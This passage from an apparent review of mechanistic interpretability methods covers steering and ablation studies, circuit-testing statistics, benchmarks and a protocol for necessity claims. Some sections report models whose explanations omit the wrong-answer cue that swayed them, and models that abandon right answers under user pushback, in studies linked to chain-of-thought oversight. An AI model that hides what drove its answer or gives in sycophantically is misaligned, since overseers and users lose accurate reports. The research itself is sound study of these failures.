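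The models settled on a sign in the late layers. In 70–100% of the errors with a clear final lead, depending on the model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers. Agarwal and colleagues then used the discovery set to choose the few late MLP layers that contributed most to the lead in each model, and to find a single direction in the residual stream that distinguished minus from plus.

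Before scoring the held-out solutions, they fixed these choices, six predictions for each model, and the criteria for passing. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 passed, which is good evidence that they did not fit their explanation to the results afterwards. Not every pass was a successful intervention, because several of the predictions for Phi-4 were, correctly, that the intervention would fail.

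The main intervention subtracted the minus direction at the chosen layers. On integration by parts, it flipped 13 of 14 held-out minus errors (93%) in Llama-3.3-70B. With so few cases, the true rate could be as low as about 66%. The same intervention flipped 8 of 12 errors (67%) on the discovery set, so the held-out rate may be slightly high.

The next table gives the results at the strongest dose, most of which combine the discovery and held-out cases. The last two columns show how often the intervention changed already-correct signs in determinants.

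| Model | Minus errors flipped, determinants | Minus errors flipped, integration | Correct minus signs changed | Correct plus signs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 81% | 95% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 76% | 63% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 54% | 59% | 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 37% | 42% | 0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 4% | 1% | 4% |

A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 minus errors across all the models, so the effect depends on the direction of the disturbance and not just its size.

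But the intervention also changed correct signs. In Llama, it changed almost every correct minus sign in the determinants and left every correct plus sign unchanged, so the direction evidently represents minus, whether or not minus is right. In Mistral, it changed most correct plus signs too, so it disrupts the choice of sign in general. A researcher who compared Mistral only with the random direction would have missed this.

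Even in Llama, one result does not fit the description of the direction as a minus signal. Subtracting the direction also flipped 43% of the determinant errors in which the model had wrongly written a plus, although subtracting a minus signal should push the model towards plus.

### Steerability and necessity

Flipping a sign by subtracting a direction is steering. It shows that intervening at a certain place in the model can change the output, but not that this place was necessary for the original output.

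Suppose minus leads plus by 4 logits and the chosen layers supply 1 of the 4. Ablating those layers leaves a lead of 3, so the model still outputs minus, and the layers are unnecessary for that answer. Steering at those layers can still change the answer, because subtracting 5 logits' worth of the minus direction there changes the lead to −1 and the model outputs plus.

Agarwal and colleagues tested necessity separately by removing the minus direction from layers. Removing it from any single layer had almost no effect, except at the end of Llama. Removing it from five chosen layers together lowered the lead of the wrong sign in Llama by 4.25 logits on held-out determinants and 7.09 on integration. In Qwen, it lowered the lead on determinants by 2.52. All three drops were larger than those from any of 40 random sets of five layers.

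In Mistral, steering flipped 76% of the errors on integration, but the joint ablation had almost no effect. The invented example has the same combination of results. A paper that reported only the steering result could easily lead readers to think that Mistral relied on those layers.

Steering flipped almost nothing in Phi-4, even though its lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 97% of determinant errors and 100% of integration errors, the highest figures of the five models. This is the opposite of what a researcher would expect from localisation.

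Agarwal and colleagues suggest the size of the margin as one explanation. In Phi-4's determinant errors, the wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits, or odds of about 50 million to one, so an intervention can lower the lead considerably without changing the sign. A stronger ablation, which also removed some attention outputs, lowered the lead in all five models on held-out data, but Phi-4 still wrote the same sign. When the researchers adjusted the dose for each case, they could flip only about half of Phi-4's errors.

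Their other explanation is redundancy. About 15 of Phi-4's late MLP layers contribute to the sign, so if an intervention changes only a few, the rest can still supply it. Self-repair could add to this.

The margin is the better supported of the two. If the 15 layers carried redundant copies of the signal, ablating all of them should have removed most of Phi-4's margin, but it removed only 1.34 of 17.8 logits. Most of the margin must therefore come from elsewhere, or other components must make up for the loss. Agarwal and colleagues ruled out individual attention heads by ablating candidates one at a time, but that test would miss heads that duplicate one another.

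They also suggest that the type of layer predicts how well steering works, because layers that always push towards minus are easy to counteract, while layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen are hard to steer. Their results do not fit this well. Llama has the clearest amplifier, yet it flipped more often on integration than any other model. Qwen has the clearest fixed push towards minus, yet only Phi-4 flipped less often.

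Another limit of the study is that Agarwal and colleagues scored the sign at one token of a replayed solution, because at high doses the models often failed to finish a solution with a readable answer. Of Llama's 42 flips on determinants, 9 replaced a correct sign with a wrong one. The new problems came from the same generators as the old ones, so the held-out set tests new matrices and integrals but not new kinds of mathematics.

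### Explanations and the cue behind an answer

Arshia Eftekharizadeh's *What Would Falsify It?* examines whether a model's explanation of its answer uses what caused the answer. The models received multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This cue made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When asked to explain their answers, the models mentioned the cue in at most 6.4% of cases.

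When a model's explanation omits the cue, the model may have used the cue to compose the explanation without mentioning it, or it may have constructed a plausible reason from the question and the answer alone. Telling these apart requires an intervention on the model's activations.

Eftekharizadeh compared each prompt with a version in which the cue named a different wrong option, and used the differences in activation to fit a direction for each pair of options. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fit explained about 95% of the variation on held-out questions (R² = 0.95). The cue is therefore very easy to read from the activations, which is unsurprising because the option's letter is in the prompt and the best layer was one of the earliest.

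The necessity test erased this direction at the end of the original question and measured the change in the model's prediction for the first token of its explanation. A score of 1 means the prediction moved as far as it would if the cue had named the other option. In Llama-3.2-3B, the score on the test questions was 0.0028, with a 95% interval of 0.0022 to 0.0035. The effect was distinguishable from zero but only about 0.3% as large as the effect of changing the cue.

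The study compared this score with two controls:

- **Random direction:** a direction drawn at random, but with the same pattern of variation as the model's activations. The cue direction had a larger effect in all three runs, even though erasing the random direction changed the activations by about 1.9 times as much.
- **Scrambled labels:** a direction fitted in exactly the same way after shuffling which option each cue named. It reproduced 61–76% of the cue direction's effect, and the edits were about the same size.

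Eftekharizadeh decided in advance that a cue direction would pass only if the control's share of the effect was reliably below 50%. Llama-3.2-3B failed this test, but it would have appeared to succeed if the random direction had been the only comparison.

The scrambled direction is a much closer match than a random one, because shuffling changes the labels but not the activations, so the fit still uses real differences between prompts that have different cues. Erasing the scrambled direction could therefore remove some genuine information about the cue, in which case 61–76% would overstate how much of the effect is generic. Eftekharizadeh adds that shuffling changes which options the fit compares, and treats the control as a stress test, not as a way of isolating the cue.

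In another experiment, from the development stage, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run in which the model answered the question into the run in which it explained the answer. This moved the prediction by 0.194 when the activations came from a prompt with the same cue, and by 0.189 when they came from a prompt with a different cue. Almost all of the effect was therefore generic, caused by inserting activations from another run regardless of the cue.

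The evidence was no better in the other two models. In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing the cue direction had no measurable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the direction's value with its value under the other cue had about 0.01% of the effect of changing the cue itself, and there was no reliable evidence of specificity.

### A qualified pass and a rule for failures

Eftekharizadeh later ran the same tests on a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. Swapping the direction's value had an effect of 0.00047, with an interval of 0.00020 to 0.00075. The effect passed against both controls in all three runs, so it counts as a success by the criteria set in advance.

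However, swapping values along the cue direction changed the activations about three times as much as swapping them along the scrambled direction, and about 12 times as much as swapping them along the random one. A bigger change should have a bigger effect whatever the direction represents. Eftekharizadeh reported this imbalance alongside the passing result and did not change the criteria after seeing the results.

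In the same model, an apparent small causal effect in the trial run did not replicate on new data. Erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the 298 trial-run questions, and the interval excluded zero. On the test questions, the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

Even a clean pass would have been ambiguous, because the test changed the cue but not the answer under discussion. The original cue agreed with that answer and the new one contradicted it, so an effect could have come from either the option named in the cue or the cue's disagreement with the answer.

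Eftekharizadeh interprets failures as "not established". A failed control shows only that this intervention, at this place and strength, did not provide evidence that the explanation uses the cue. The explanation could still use the cue, because the model might store the relevant information in another direction, spread it over several token positions, or encode it in a way that erasing one direction doesn't disturb.

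This caution is well founded, especially given how the study chose its layers. It used the layer where the cue was easiest to read, which tends to be close to the input, but the explanation may draw on the cue at a much later layer. To avoid biasing the test, Eftekharizadeh did not choose the layer by the intervention's effect. Doing so on the development questions alone would also have avoided that bias, and it would have given the intervention a better chance of detecting an effect.

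### A promising site that did not hold up

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, used a similar cue, a professor's supposed endorsement of a wrong answer. They searched 144 sites in DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model, for one where patching would undo the cue's influence. The sites spanned six layers and 24 token positions. They compared 33 cases in which the cue had changed the model's answer with 33 matched cases in which it had not.

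They patched each site's activation from the run without the cue into the run with it, and scored how much of the original preference for the right answer came back:

restoration = (patched margin − cued margin) / (original margin − cued margin)

The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the suggested one. At the best site, restoration was higher in the changed cases than in the controls, but this difference was negative in both follow-up tests. In one, Li and colleagues patched the most promising sites together. In the other, they chose the sites using some of the changed cases and tested them on the rest.

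The negative results do not mean that the cue acts less strongly in the changed cases, because each score measures a patch's effect relative to the cue's. If the cue lowers a control's margin only from 2 to 1.9, a patch that adds 0.1 scores 100%. If the cue lowers the margin from 2 to −2 in another case, a patch that adds 2 scores only 50%, though its effect is 20 times as large. Li and colleagues also limited all scores to between 0 and 1, which hides larger effects. They conclude only that their methods did not find a compact site responsible for the behaviour.

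### Ablating a capitulation direction

Models often abandon a right answer when a user objects to it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that distinguishes cases where a model gives in from cases where it holds firm. They required the direction to separate the two with an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions left out of the fitting. AUROC is the chance that a random case of giving in scores higher than a random case of holding firm, so guessing would give 0.5.

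They then ablated the direction at every layer and tested the models on held-out questions.

| Model | AUROC | Change in rate of switching to a wrong answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passed) | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (barely passed) | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (rejected) | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate of giving in fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, so about three quarters of the behaviour remained. This is evidence that the direction contributes to the behaviour, but not that the model depends on the direction.

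Aamir and Bin Adil treat the rejected direction in the 1.5B model as a negative control. They argue that because ablating it did nothing, the effect in the 7B model cannot be a general result of ablating a direction. But the control's interval includes a drop of 4.8 points, so ablation could have had the same effect in both models. Because the control comes from a different model, ablating random directions in Qwen2.5-7B would also have been a more direct test, but the paper does not report one.

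The Llama result is more informative, because its interval excludes a drop of 4.8 points. The direction had passed the AUROC test and predicted capitulation better than chance, but ablating it did not reduce capitulation. About 13% of responses in that experiment degenerated into repetition, with or without the ablation, so the model was not behaving quite normally.

### A transfer test that passed

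*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) tested whether part of an activation carries an operation from one set of symbols to another. The successful case used the operations "next" and "previous" on the numbers 0 to 15 and the letters a to p.

For example, Shan subtracted Qwen2.5-7B's activation for "the number after 3" from its activation for "the number before 3". The difference should represent a change from "next" to "previous", so adding it to the activation for "the letter after i" should move the answer from "j" towards "h". Shan paired 3 with i, which is letter 8 counting from zero, so the intervention could not succeed by copying the answer's position.

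Shan fixed a list of 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations before looking at the confirmation data. Five passed on the construction data and three on the confirmation data, but only one passed on both. Of the four that passed only on the construction data, two failed the confirmation test after correction for testing 36 candidates. For the other two, the model did not answer the confirmation prompts accurately enough to run the test.

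In the combination that passed both, adding the difference moved the model 55% of the way to the new answer. Random directions of the same size moved it about 3%, and differences taken from the wrong operation moved it about 29%, more than half as far as the right one. Interventions designed to change nothing had no effect.

The excess over the wrong operation was reliable (p = 0.007 after correction), so part of the effect depends on the operation. The excess was larger for transfer from numbers to letters (37 percentage points) than from letters to numbers (16 points).

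Shan repeated the successful test with different software and got the same figures. This makes a programming error in the first version less likely but adds no new data. Each half of the original experiment covered all 16 positions, so confirmation could not show that the effect extends to positions outside the search. The result also covers only one model and one wording of the prompt, and the experiment did not test necessity.

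### What each effect survived

In this table, a matched control shares a relevant property besides size with the tested component or direction, such as its layer or how the researcher obtained it. Specificity means the effect is limited to the behaviour or information named in the claim.

| Study and effect | New data | Random control | Matched control | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang: five heads, GPT-2 small | Survived | Survived | Survived against heads from the same layers | Failed |
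| Huang: five heads, DistilGPT2 | Survived | Survived | Survived against heads from the same layers | Survived on one control task |
| Agarwal and colleagues: steering signs, Llama | Survived | Survived | Survived against control layers | Mostly specific to minus signs, not to errors |
| Agarwal and colleagues: steering signs, Phi-4 | Almost no effect | No effect to compare | No effect to compare | No effect to compare |
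| Eftekharizadeh: erasing the cue direction, Llama-3.2-3B | Survived | Survived | Failed against scrambled labels | Not established |
| Eftekharizadeh: swapping the cue direction's value, Llama-3.2-1B | Survived | Survived, with unequal edits | Survived, with unequal edits | Unclear |
| Li and colleagues: patching sites for the authority cue | Failed | Not reported for the held-out test | Failed against unchanged cases | Not established |
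| Aamir and Bin Adil: capitulation direction, Qwen2.5-7B | Survived | Not reported | Only directions from other models | Not tested on other tasks |
| Shan: transfer from "next" to "previous" | Survived, on the same 16 positions | Survived | Survived against the wrong operation | Partial, since the wrong operation had about half the effect |

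## What evidence a mechanistic claim needs

The researchers who ran held-out tests in 2026 each chose their own controls and pass marks, so a result that passed in one study might have failed in another. Other researchers have proposed common standards, including statistical tests for a single circuit, a shared benchmark and rules for wording a claim.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

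*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents five tests that a researcher can apply to any circuit. Each test has a null hypothesis, which the researcher rejects only if the observed data would be very unlikely if it were true.

| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of prompts | Keeps the null hypothesis |
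| Independence | After the circuit is ablated, the model's scores are unrelated to its original scores | Keeps the null hypothesis |
| Minimality | Removing a given circuit edge has a bigger effect than removing an irrelevant edge, more than 90% of the time | Keeps the null hypothesis for every edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | Rejects the null hypothesis |
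| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating at most 90% of random circuits | Rejects the null hypothesis |

To test equivalence, the researcher counts how often the circuit outperforms the model. To test independence, the researcher measures how closely prompts' scores before ablation are related to their scores afterwards, then checks whether randomly shuffled pairs are related as closely. To get irrelevant edges for comparison in the minimality test, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and removed one of the new edges. The last two tests compare the circuit with 100 random ones.

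Shi and colleagues tested two circuits in compiled transformers, whose algorithms are known, and four that researchers had found in trained models. The table omits the sufficiency results because they depend on the size of the random circuits.

| Test | Compiled (both) | Induction | IOI | Greater-Than | Python documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
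| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Partial necessity, compared with edges outside the circuit | Not reported | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, compared with edges from the whole model | Not reported | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The main text describes the Python documentation circuit as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges had a larger effect than irrelevant edges. The Greater-Than circuit stayed equally faithful after losing about half its edges, and the IOI circuit after losing about a fifth. In tests of sufficiency, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The four circuits are therefore not arbitrary collections of edges, but none is ideal.

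Some of the failures reflect the tests more than the circuits. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model therefore fails, while one that scores 5 above it on half the prompts and 5 below it on the rest passes.

The independence test can also give the wrong result on necessity. Suppose the full model's logit differences on three prompts are 2, 3 and 4, and ablating the circuit lowers each by 5. The ablated model gives the wrong answer the higher logit on every prompt, but the circuit fails the test because the new differences of −3, −2 and −1 still increase with the originals. If the ablated model instead has a logit difference of 3 on every prompt, the circuit passes even though the behaviour has survived.

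Partial necessity is closer to the necessity test that a circuit claim needs, because it measures the damage from ablation and compares it with a control. But that damage can also be misleading. On the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, ablating the whole model had less effect than ablating the circuit alone when the ablation used values from corrupted prompts, but not when it used zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that a large effect from removing a circuit is not enough to establish its quality.

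Tests that a circuit passes when the researcher fails to reject the null hypothesis have another weakness. They are easier to pass with a small or noisy sample, because rejection is then less likely. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

### Scoring circuits on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on it. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models range from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1.

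MIB divides each task's data into four parts. Researchers find circuits on the training set, tune their methods on the validation set and check progress on a public test set. The fourth part is a private test set, which they cannot see and can only be scored on by uploading their circuits. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects that do not appear in the public training or test data. The private set protects against tuning to the test data and against circuits that depend on particular words, but its sentences still follow the same task format.

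A method submits circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. MIB ablates everything outside each circuit and computes

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

It then plots faithfulness against circuit size and summarises the curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so a higher value means the circuits favour the right answer more strongly. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 means the circuits match the full model at every size.

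The table gives CMD on the private test set for some of the methods that Arad and colleagues compared. The last row is a competition entry that repeatedly resampled the training prompts, dropped edges whose scores changed sign, and used an optimiser to choose among the rest.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Llama-3.1 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Harder ARC questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
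| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Resampling and optimiser | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | Not reported |

The methods score nearly perfectly on IOI, so their scores there hardly differ. Their scores still differ on the harder tasks, and a method that leads on one can do badly on another. Scores on the multiple-choice test are less precise because it has only 50 private questions.

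A circuit can score higher on CPR by differing from the model. The best method on IOI in GPT-2, which averages the scores of four search methods, had a CPR of 2.43. Circuits that matched the model at every size would score about 1. The method's circuits favoured the right name much more strongly than GPT-2 does, presumably because they left out components that work against it. Such a circuit may help improve performance, but it is a poor account of how the model normally behaves.

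Neither CPR nor CMD measures necessity, because MIB always ablates what is outside the circuit.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, add the missing measurement. Their "kill" score is the damage from ablating the circuit, as a share of the damage from ablating every candidate component:

kill = (full score − score without the circuit) / (full score − score without any candidates)

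The kill score compares the damage from ablating a circuit with the damage from ablating all the candidates, measured on held-out prompts while the rest of the model recomputes. A score of 1 means the damage is equal, and the score can go higher. The figures in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* give the 26 IOI heads a kill score of 1.29, because ablating them did more damage than ablating all 144 heads.

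A second score, "net", is the kill score minus the average damage to other tasks. Suppose a circuit has a kill score of 0.9 on its own task and scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3 on four others. The negative score counts as zero, so that an improvement on one task cannot offset damage to another. The average damage is therefore 0.3, and net is 0.6. A circuit can have a low net score without being faulty. The IOI circuit, for example, includes induction heads, so removing it ought to harm a task that requires copying repeated text.

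In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported that one run of their search method, JuntaLearner, beat a recent competitor's published circuits on kill, net and CMD. They used MIB's public test set, which protects less against tuning than the private one, although they say they did not tune the run. JuntaLearner usually trains directly on the effect of ablating sets of components, so its advantage on kill partly follows from its objective.

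A circuit could do well on all these scores even if the researcher were wrong about what its parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that benchmarks such as MIB evaluate whether a circuit has been located correctly, and that researchers have rarely benchmarked explanations of what its components do. Testing an explanation requires something like causal scrubbing, or checking a prediction about prompts on which the proposed mechanism should fail.

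### Checklists that leave something out

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) provides software that automatically runs six checks on a circuit, none of which measures necessity. The checks cover two forms of sufficiency, stability when the data are resampled, robustness to different corrupted prompts, comparison with circuits of equal size, and transfer to a related task.

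Their transfer score, which divides faithfulness on the new task by faithfulness on the old one, also needs to be reported with both values. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.2 on both tasks gets a perfect score of 1, although it explains little of either.

Barez and colleagues include necessity, sufficiency and specificity in their framework, and recommend testing the first two against random components of matched size. They define specificity as the effect on the claimed behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on all tested behaviours. For Huang's five heads in GPT-2 small, the effects were 0.41 nats on copying and about 0.27 on addition, so specificity is about 0.60. With two tasks, 0.50 would mean equal effects. The value depends on which tasks are tested, so it means little without a list of them.

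Under their protocol, researchers define the scope of the claim, establish baselines, apply the method, evaluate it on several dimensions and report unfavourable results. None of these steps requires separate discovery and held-out prompts, so a researcher could follow the whole protocol and still report an effect inflated by selection.

### Matching the claim to the causal evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that the wording of a claim should match the kind of evidence behind it. They use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which rises from associations to the effects of interventions to counterfactuals about a particular case. Evidence from a lower level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one.

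They illustrate this with refusal. Being able to predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then the intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions, but this doesn't show that the site is "the" refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks. A counterfactual claim is about one prompt, for example that a certain change would have made the model refuse a request it answered.

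One objection is that the ladder comes from fields where nobody can observe the same case under two conditions. A doctor cannot see how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it, whereas a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt and measure the counterfactual for any precisely stated ablation.

The objection holds for components but not for concepts. The question "Would the model have answered differently if head 9.9 had output its average value?" has a definite answer. The question "Would it have answered differently if it had not recognised the request as harmful?" has a definite answer only if researchers agree on which change to the activations removes that recognition and nothing else. The ladder is therefore most useful for claims about what a component represents. For claims about necessity, its main requirement is that researchers name the intervention and what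 stays fixed.

### Stating the assumptions behind a test

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that a good validation score establishes a causal claim only if certain assumptions hold. For patching, they list three: the chosen components cover all the causal routes, the patch does not activate a dormant route, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. They borrow the idea from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect normally state the conditions under which their data would reveal it.

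They want every paper with a causal claim to do five things:

1. State in the abstract that the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy for establishing it.
3. List the assumptions.
4. Test at least one of them.
5. Explain how the conclusion would change if they were false.

The evidence that papers fail to disclose their assumptions is weaker than the argument for disclosing them. Lin and Liu audited ten deliberately chosen papers, and one person did the coding. None had a section devoted to its assumptions, though six discussed them in part. In a larger audit of 30 papers, two people read only titles, abstracts and publication details. They found no dedicated sections, but an abstract would not normally show whether a paper has one. They also agreed only slightly better than chance on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's κ of 0.26).

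A stronger objection is that disclosure can become a formality. Researchers could list "no dormant routes" as an assumption, leave it untested and still call their circuit the mechanism. Interpretability researchers can test many of their assumptions directly, unlike economists, who often have to rely on theirs because they cannot rerun history. Wang and colleagues tested whether their IOI circuit was complete and reported that it failed the hardest test, which is much more informative than saying they had assumed completeness.

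Disclosing assumptions is valuable where testing is incomplete, as it usually is for dormant routes, because readers can then see which experiment could overturn the claim. But disclosure should supplement the necessity test, and researchers should not assume anything that a feasible ablation could check.

### Usefulness as the standard

Some researchers think this concern with mechanisms is misplaced. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2025) take the pragmatic view that researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would advance an ultimate goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. This avoids the problem that a method can score well on internal measures yet reveal little about what a model learned.

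Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task is informative only if it depends on something that also matters outside that task. They cite work in which probes trained on sparse autoencoder features failed when the data changed. Knowing why the method worked could have helped researchers predict when it would fail.

A pragmatist could answer that the way to fix a narrow test is to broaden it. A company that wants to detect harmful requests can test its detector on new topics, languages and styles of attack. The detector may pass even if the model never uses the activations the detector reads. If causal necessity were required, the company would then have to reject a useful detector for a reason unrelated to how well it detects harmful requests.

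Researchers can use task performance as the standard if they claim only that a method performs well, but task performance does not support a claim about how the model works. For example, Agarwal and colleagues' steering worked well in Mistral even though ablation gave no sign that the model relied on the steered layers.

### When observation predicts new behaviour

Observing a model without intervening on it may reveal how it will behave on unfamiliar data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on an artificial classification task. Tests on inputs unlike the training data showed that the models had learned different rules. Models whose attention had a hierarchical pattern on familiar inputs usually applied a hierarchical rule to the new ones, even when ablation indicated that the rule did not rely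 on that pattern.

The result challenges the idea that only necessary components are worth studying. A pattern can reliably indicate what a model has learned without being part of the mechanism that produces the model's behaviour.

However, the researchers could establish the relationship only because they had hundreds of comparable models and could see how each one generalised. Someone studying a single large model can't make that comparison. The relationship could also disappear if a developer changed the training method, since no evidence connects the pattern to the model's computation. The study supports using observations as predictors after checking them on many models, but it gives no reason to call a pattern a mechanism.

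### A protocol for a necessity claim

A researcher who wants to claim that a model relies on a circuit can combine the useful parts of these standards in six steps.

1. **State the claim and its scope.** Name the model, the behaviour, the kinds of prompt, the components and the form of ablation. "These 12 heads are necessary for IOI" is too vague. "Mean-ablating these 12 heads removes most of GPT-2 small's preference for the indirect object in English sentences with two names" is testable.
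2. **Split the data by family.** Put all prompts from the same template, question or source on the same side of the split. With 20 sentence templates, for example, use 12 for discovery and hold out eight.
3. **Search, then freeze.** Use the discovery set to choose the circuit, any backups, the intervention site, the replacement values and the metric. Write down the pass mark and the smallest effect that would matter before looking at any held-out effects.
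4. **Run the held-out ablations once.** Ablate the circuit to test necessity, everything outside it to test sufficiency, and the circuit together with its backups to test joint necessity.
5. **Run the controls.** Repeat the ablations on sets of components with the same size and spread across layers. Ablate the circuit on other tasks as well, including one that needs similar information.
6. **Report every planned result.** Give each effect with its interval, the results for each prompt family, and any tests that failed or could not run.

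The order of steps 3 and 4 matters most. If researchers change the circuit after seeing held-out results, they need new prompts for the next test. Researchers who want to check results as they arrive can use intervals designed for repeated checks, such as Asiaee's, but they still have to decide in advance what they are measuring.

Some checks on held-out data are harmless because they do not involve the circuit. For example, the researcher can confirm that the intact model performs the task on the new templates and that the metric starts high enough to show a drop. The frozen plan should include the rule for discarding prompts, since a researcher could otherwise remove inconvenient ones later.

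Suppose the plan for the 12 heads requires the ablation to remove at least half of the logit difference, with the whole 95% interval above that level. It also requires the effect to exceed that of all 99 matched sets and to be at least twice as large, as a share of the original score, as the effect on subject–verb agreement. The held-out results are as follows:

| Held-out test | Share of the original score lost |
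|---|---|
| Ablating the 12 heads | 70% (interval 58–82%) |
| Ablating matched sets | 15% on average, 34% at most |
| Ablating the 12 heads, subject–verb agreement | 20% |
| Ablating everything outside the 12 heads | 45% |

The necessity claim passes because a circuit no different from the matched sets would have had only a 1 in 100 chance of doing the most damage. But the isolated circuit keeps only 55% of the original score, so the researcher cannot claim that the 12 heads perform the task by themselves.

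The thresholds in this example are matters of judgement, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds may have no theoretical basis. Setting them in advance prevents the researcher from choosing ones that the result happens to meet, though it does not make them correct. Readers who prefer a stricter threshold can apply it to the reported interval.

Barez and colleagues also suggest reporting coverage, the share of prompts on which the intervention has at least a minimum effect. In the example, a 70% average loss could mean a similar loss on all eight templates, or a total loss on five and a small loss on the other three.

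### Finding the cause of a failure

A failed necessity test shows that the claim is wrong as stated, but not why. Measuring both influence and necessity on both sets of prompts narrows down the possible reasons. The table gives three invented cases. Each figure is the share of the original logit difference that disappears.

| Case | Influence, discovery set | Influence, held-out set | Necessity, discovery set | Necessity, held-out set |
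|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 70% | 5% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 70% | 5% |

In case A, the path has lost its influence on the new data. Either the search selected components whose effects were large by chance, or the model uses the circuit only for the discovery templates. The researcher can distinguish these explanations by testing fresh prompts drawn from the discovery templates. If the effect disappears there too, chance selection is the likely cause. If it remains, the circuit depends on something the discovery templates share.

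In case B, the path influences the output on both sets of prompts but is not necessary for it on either. The model may have a backup mechanism, or the influence score may have been misleading.

One way to look for a backup is to ablate the circuit again while holding later components at their clean values, so that they cannot compensate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a version of this on IOI. When they ablated each group of heads alone, the backup name movers had a larger effect than the main ones (0.74 compared with 0.14). When they averaged over experiments that ablated different sets of heads and held some later heads at their clean values, the main name movers had the larger effect (1.16 compared with 0.60).

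A large effect under these conditions means that something normally compensates for the circuit. The circuit still fails the necessity test, because the intact model can use that backup.

If the effect stays small, the researcher should check how the original influence score was obtained. The score may have been a poor gradient estimate, or a learned direction may have opened a route that the model does not normally use. The circuit and another route could also each be enough to produce the behaviour, in which case the researcher must ablate both to show that the model needs at least one of them.

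Case C is easy to misread because the influence score holds up perfectly. The model needs the circuit on the discovery prompts but has another route on the new ones, which might, for example, contain an extra clue to the right answer. The original finding was correct for its templates, so the researcher can narrow the claim to them or look for the other route. Either way, the revised claim needs to be tested on another held-out set.

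Before accepting any of these explanations, the researcher should confirm that the ablation was in the right place and that the metric was not at its floor or ceiling.

### How much a null result can rule out

If a necessity effect is indistinguishable from zero, the circuit may be unnecessary, or the test may have been too small to detect the effect. The width of the confidence interval shows which conclusion the data support.

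Suppose the drop in log-probability after ablation varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. For n independent prompts, an approximate 95% interval extends on either side of the average by

1.96 × 0.5 / √n

With 9 prompts, the margin is 1.96 × 0.5 / 3, or about ±0.33 nats. With 100 prompts, it is 1.96 × 0.5 / 10, or about ±0.10.

If the average drop is 0.05 nats, the two tests have very different implications.

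| Prompts | 95% interval | Largest drop in the interval | Reduction in the right answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.28 to 0.38 | 0.38 nats | 32% |
| 100 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 nats | 14% |

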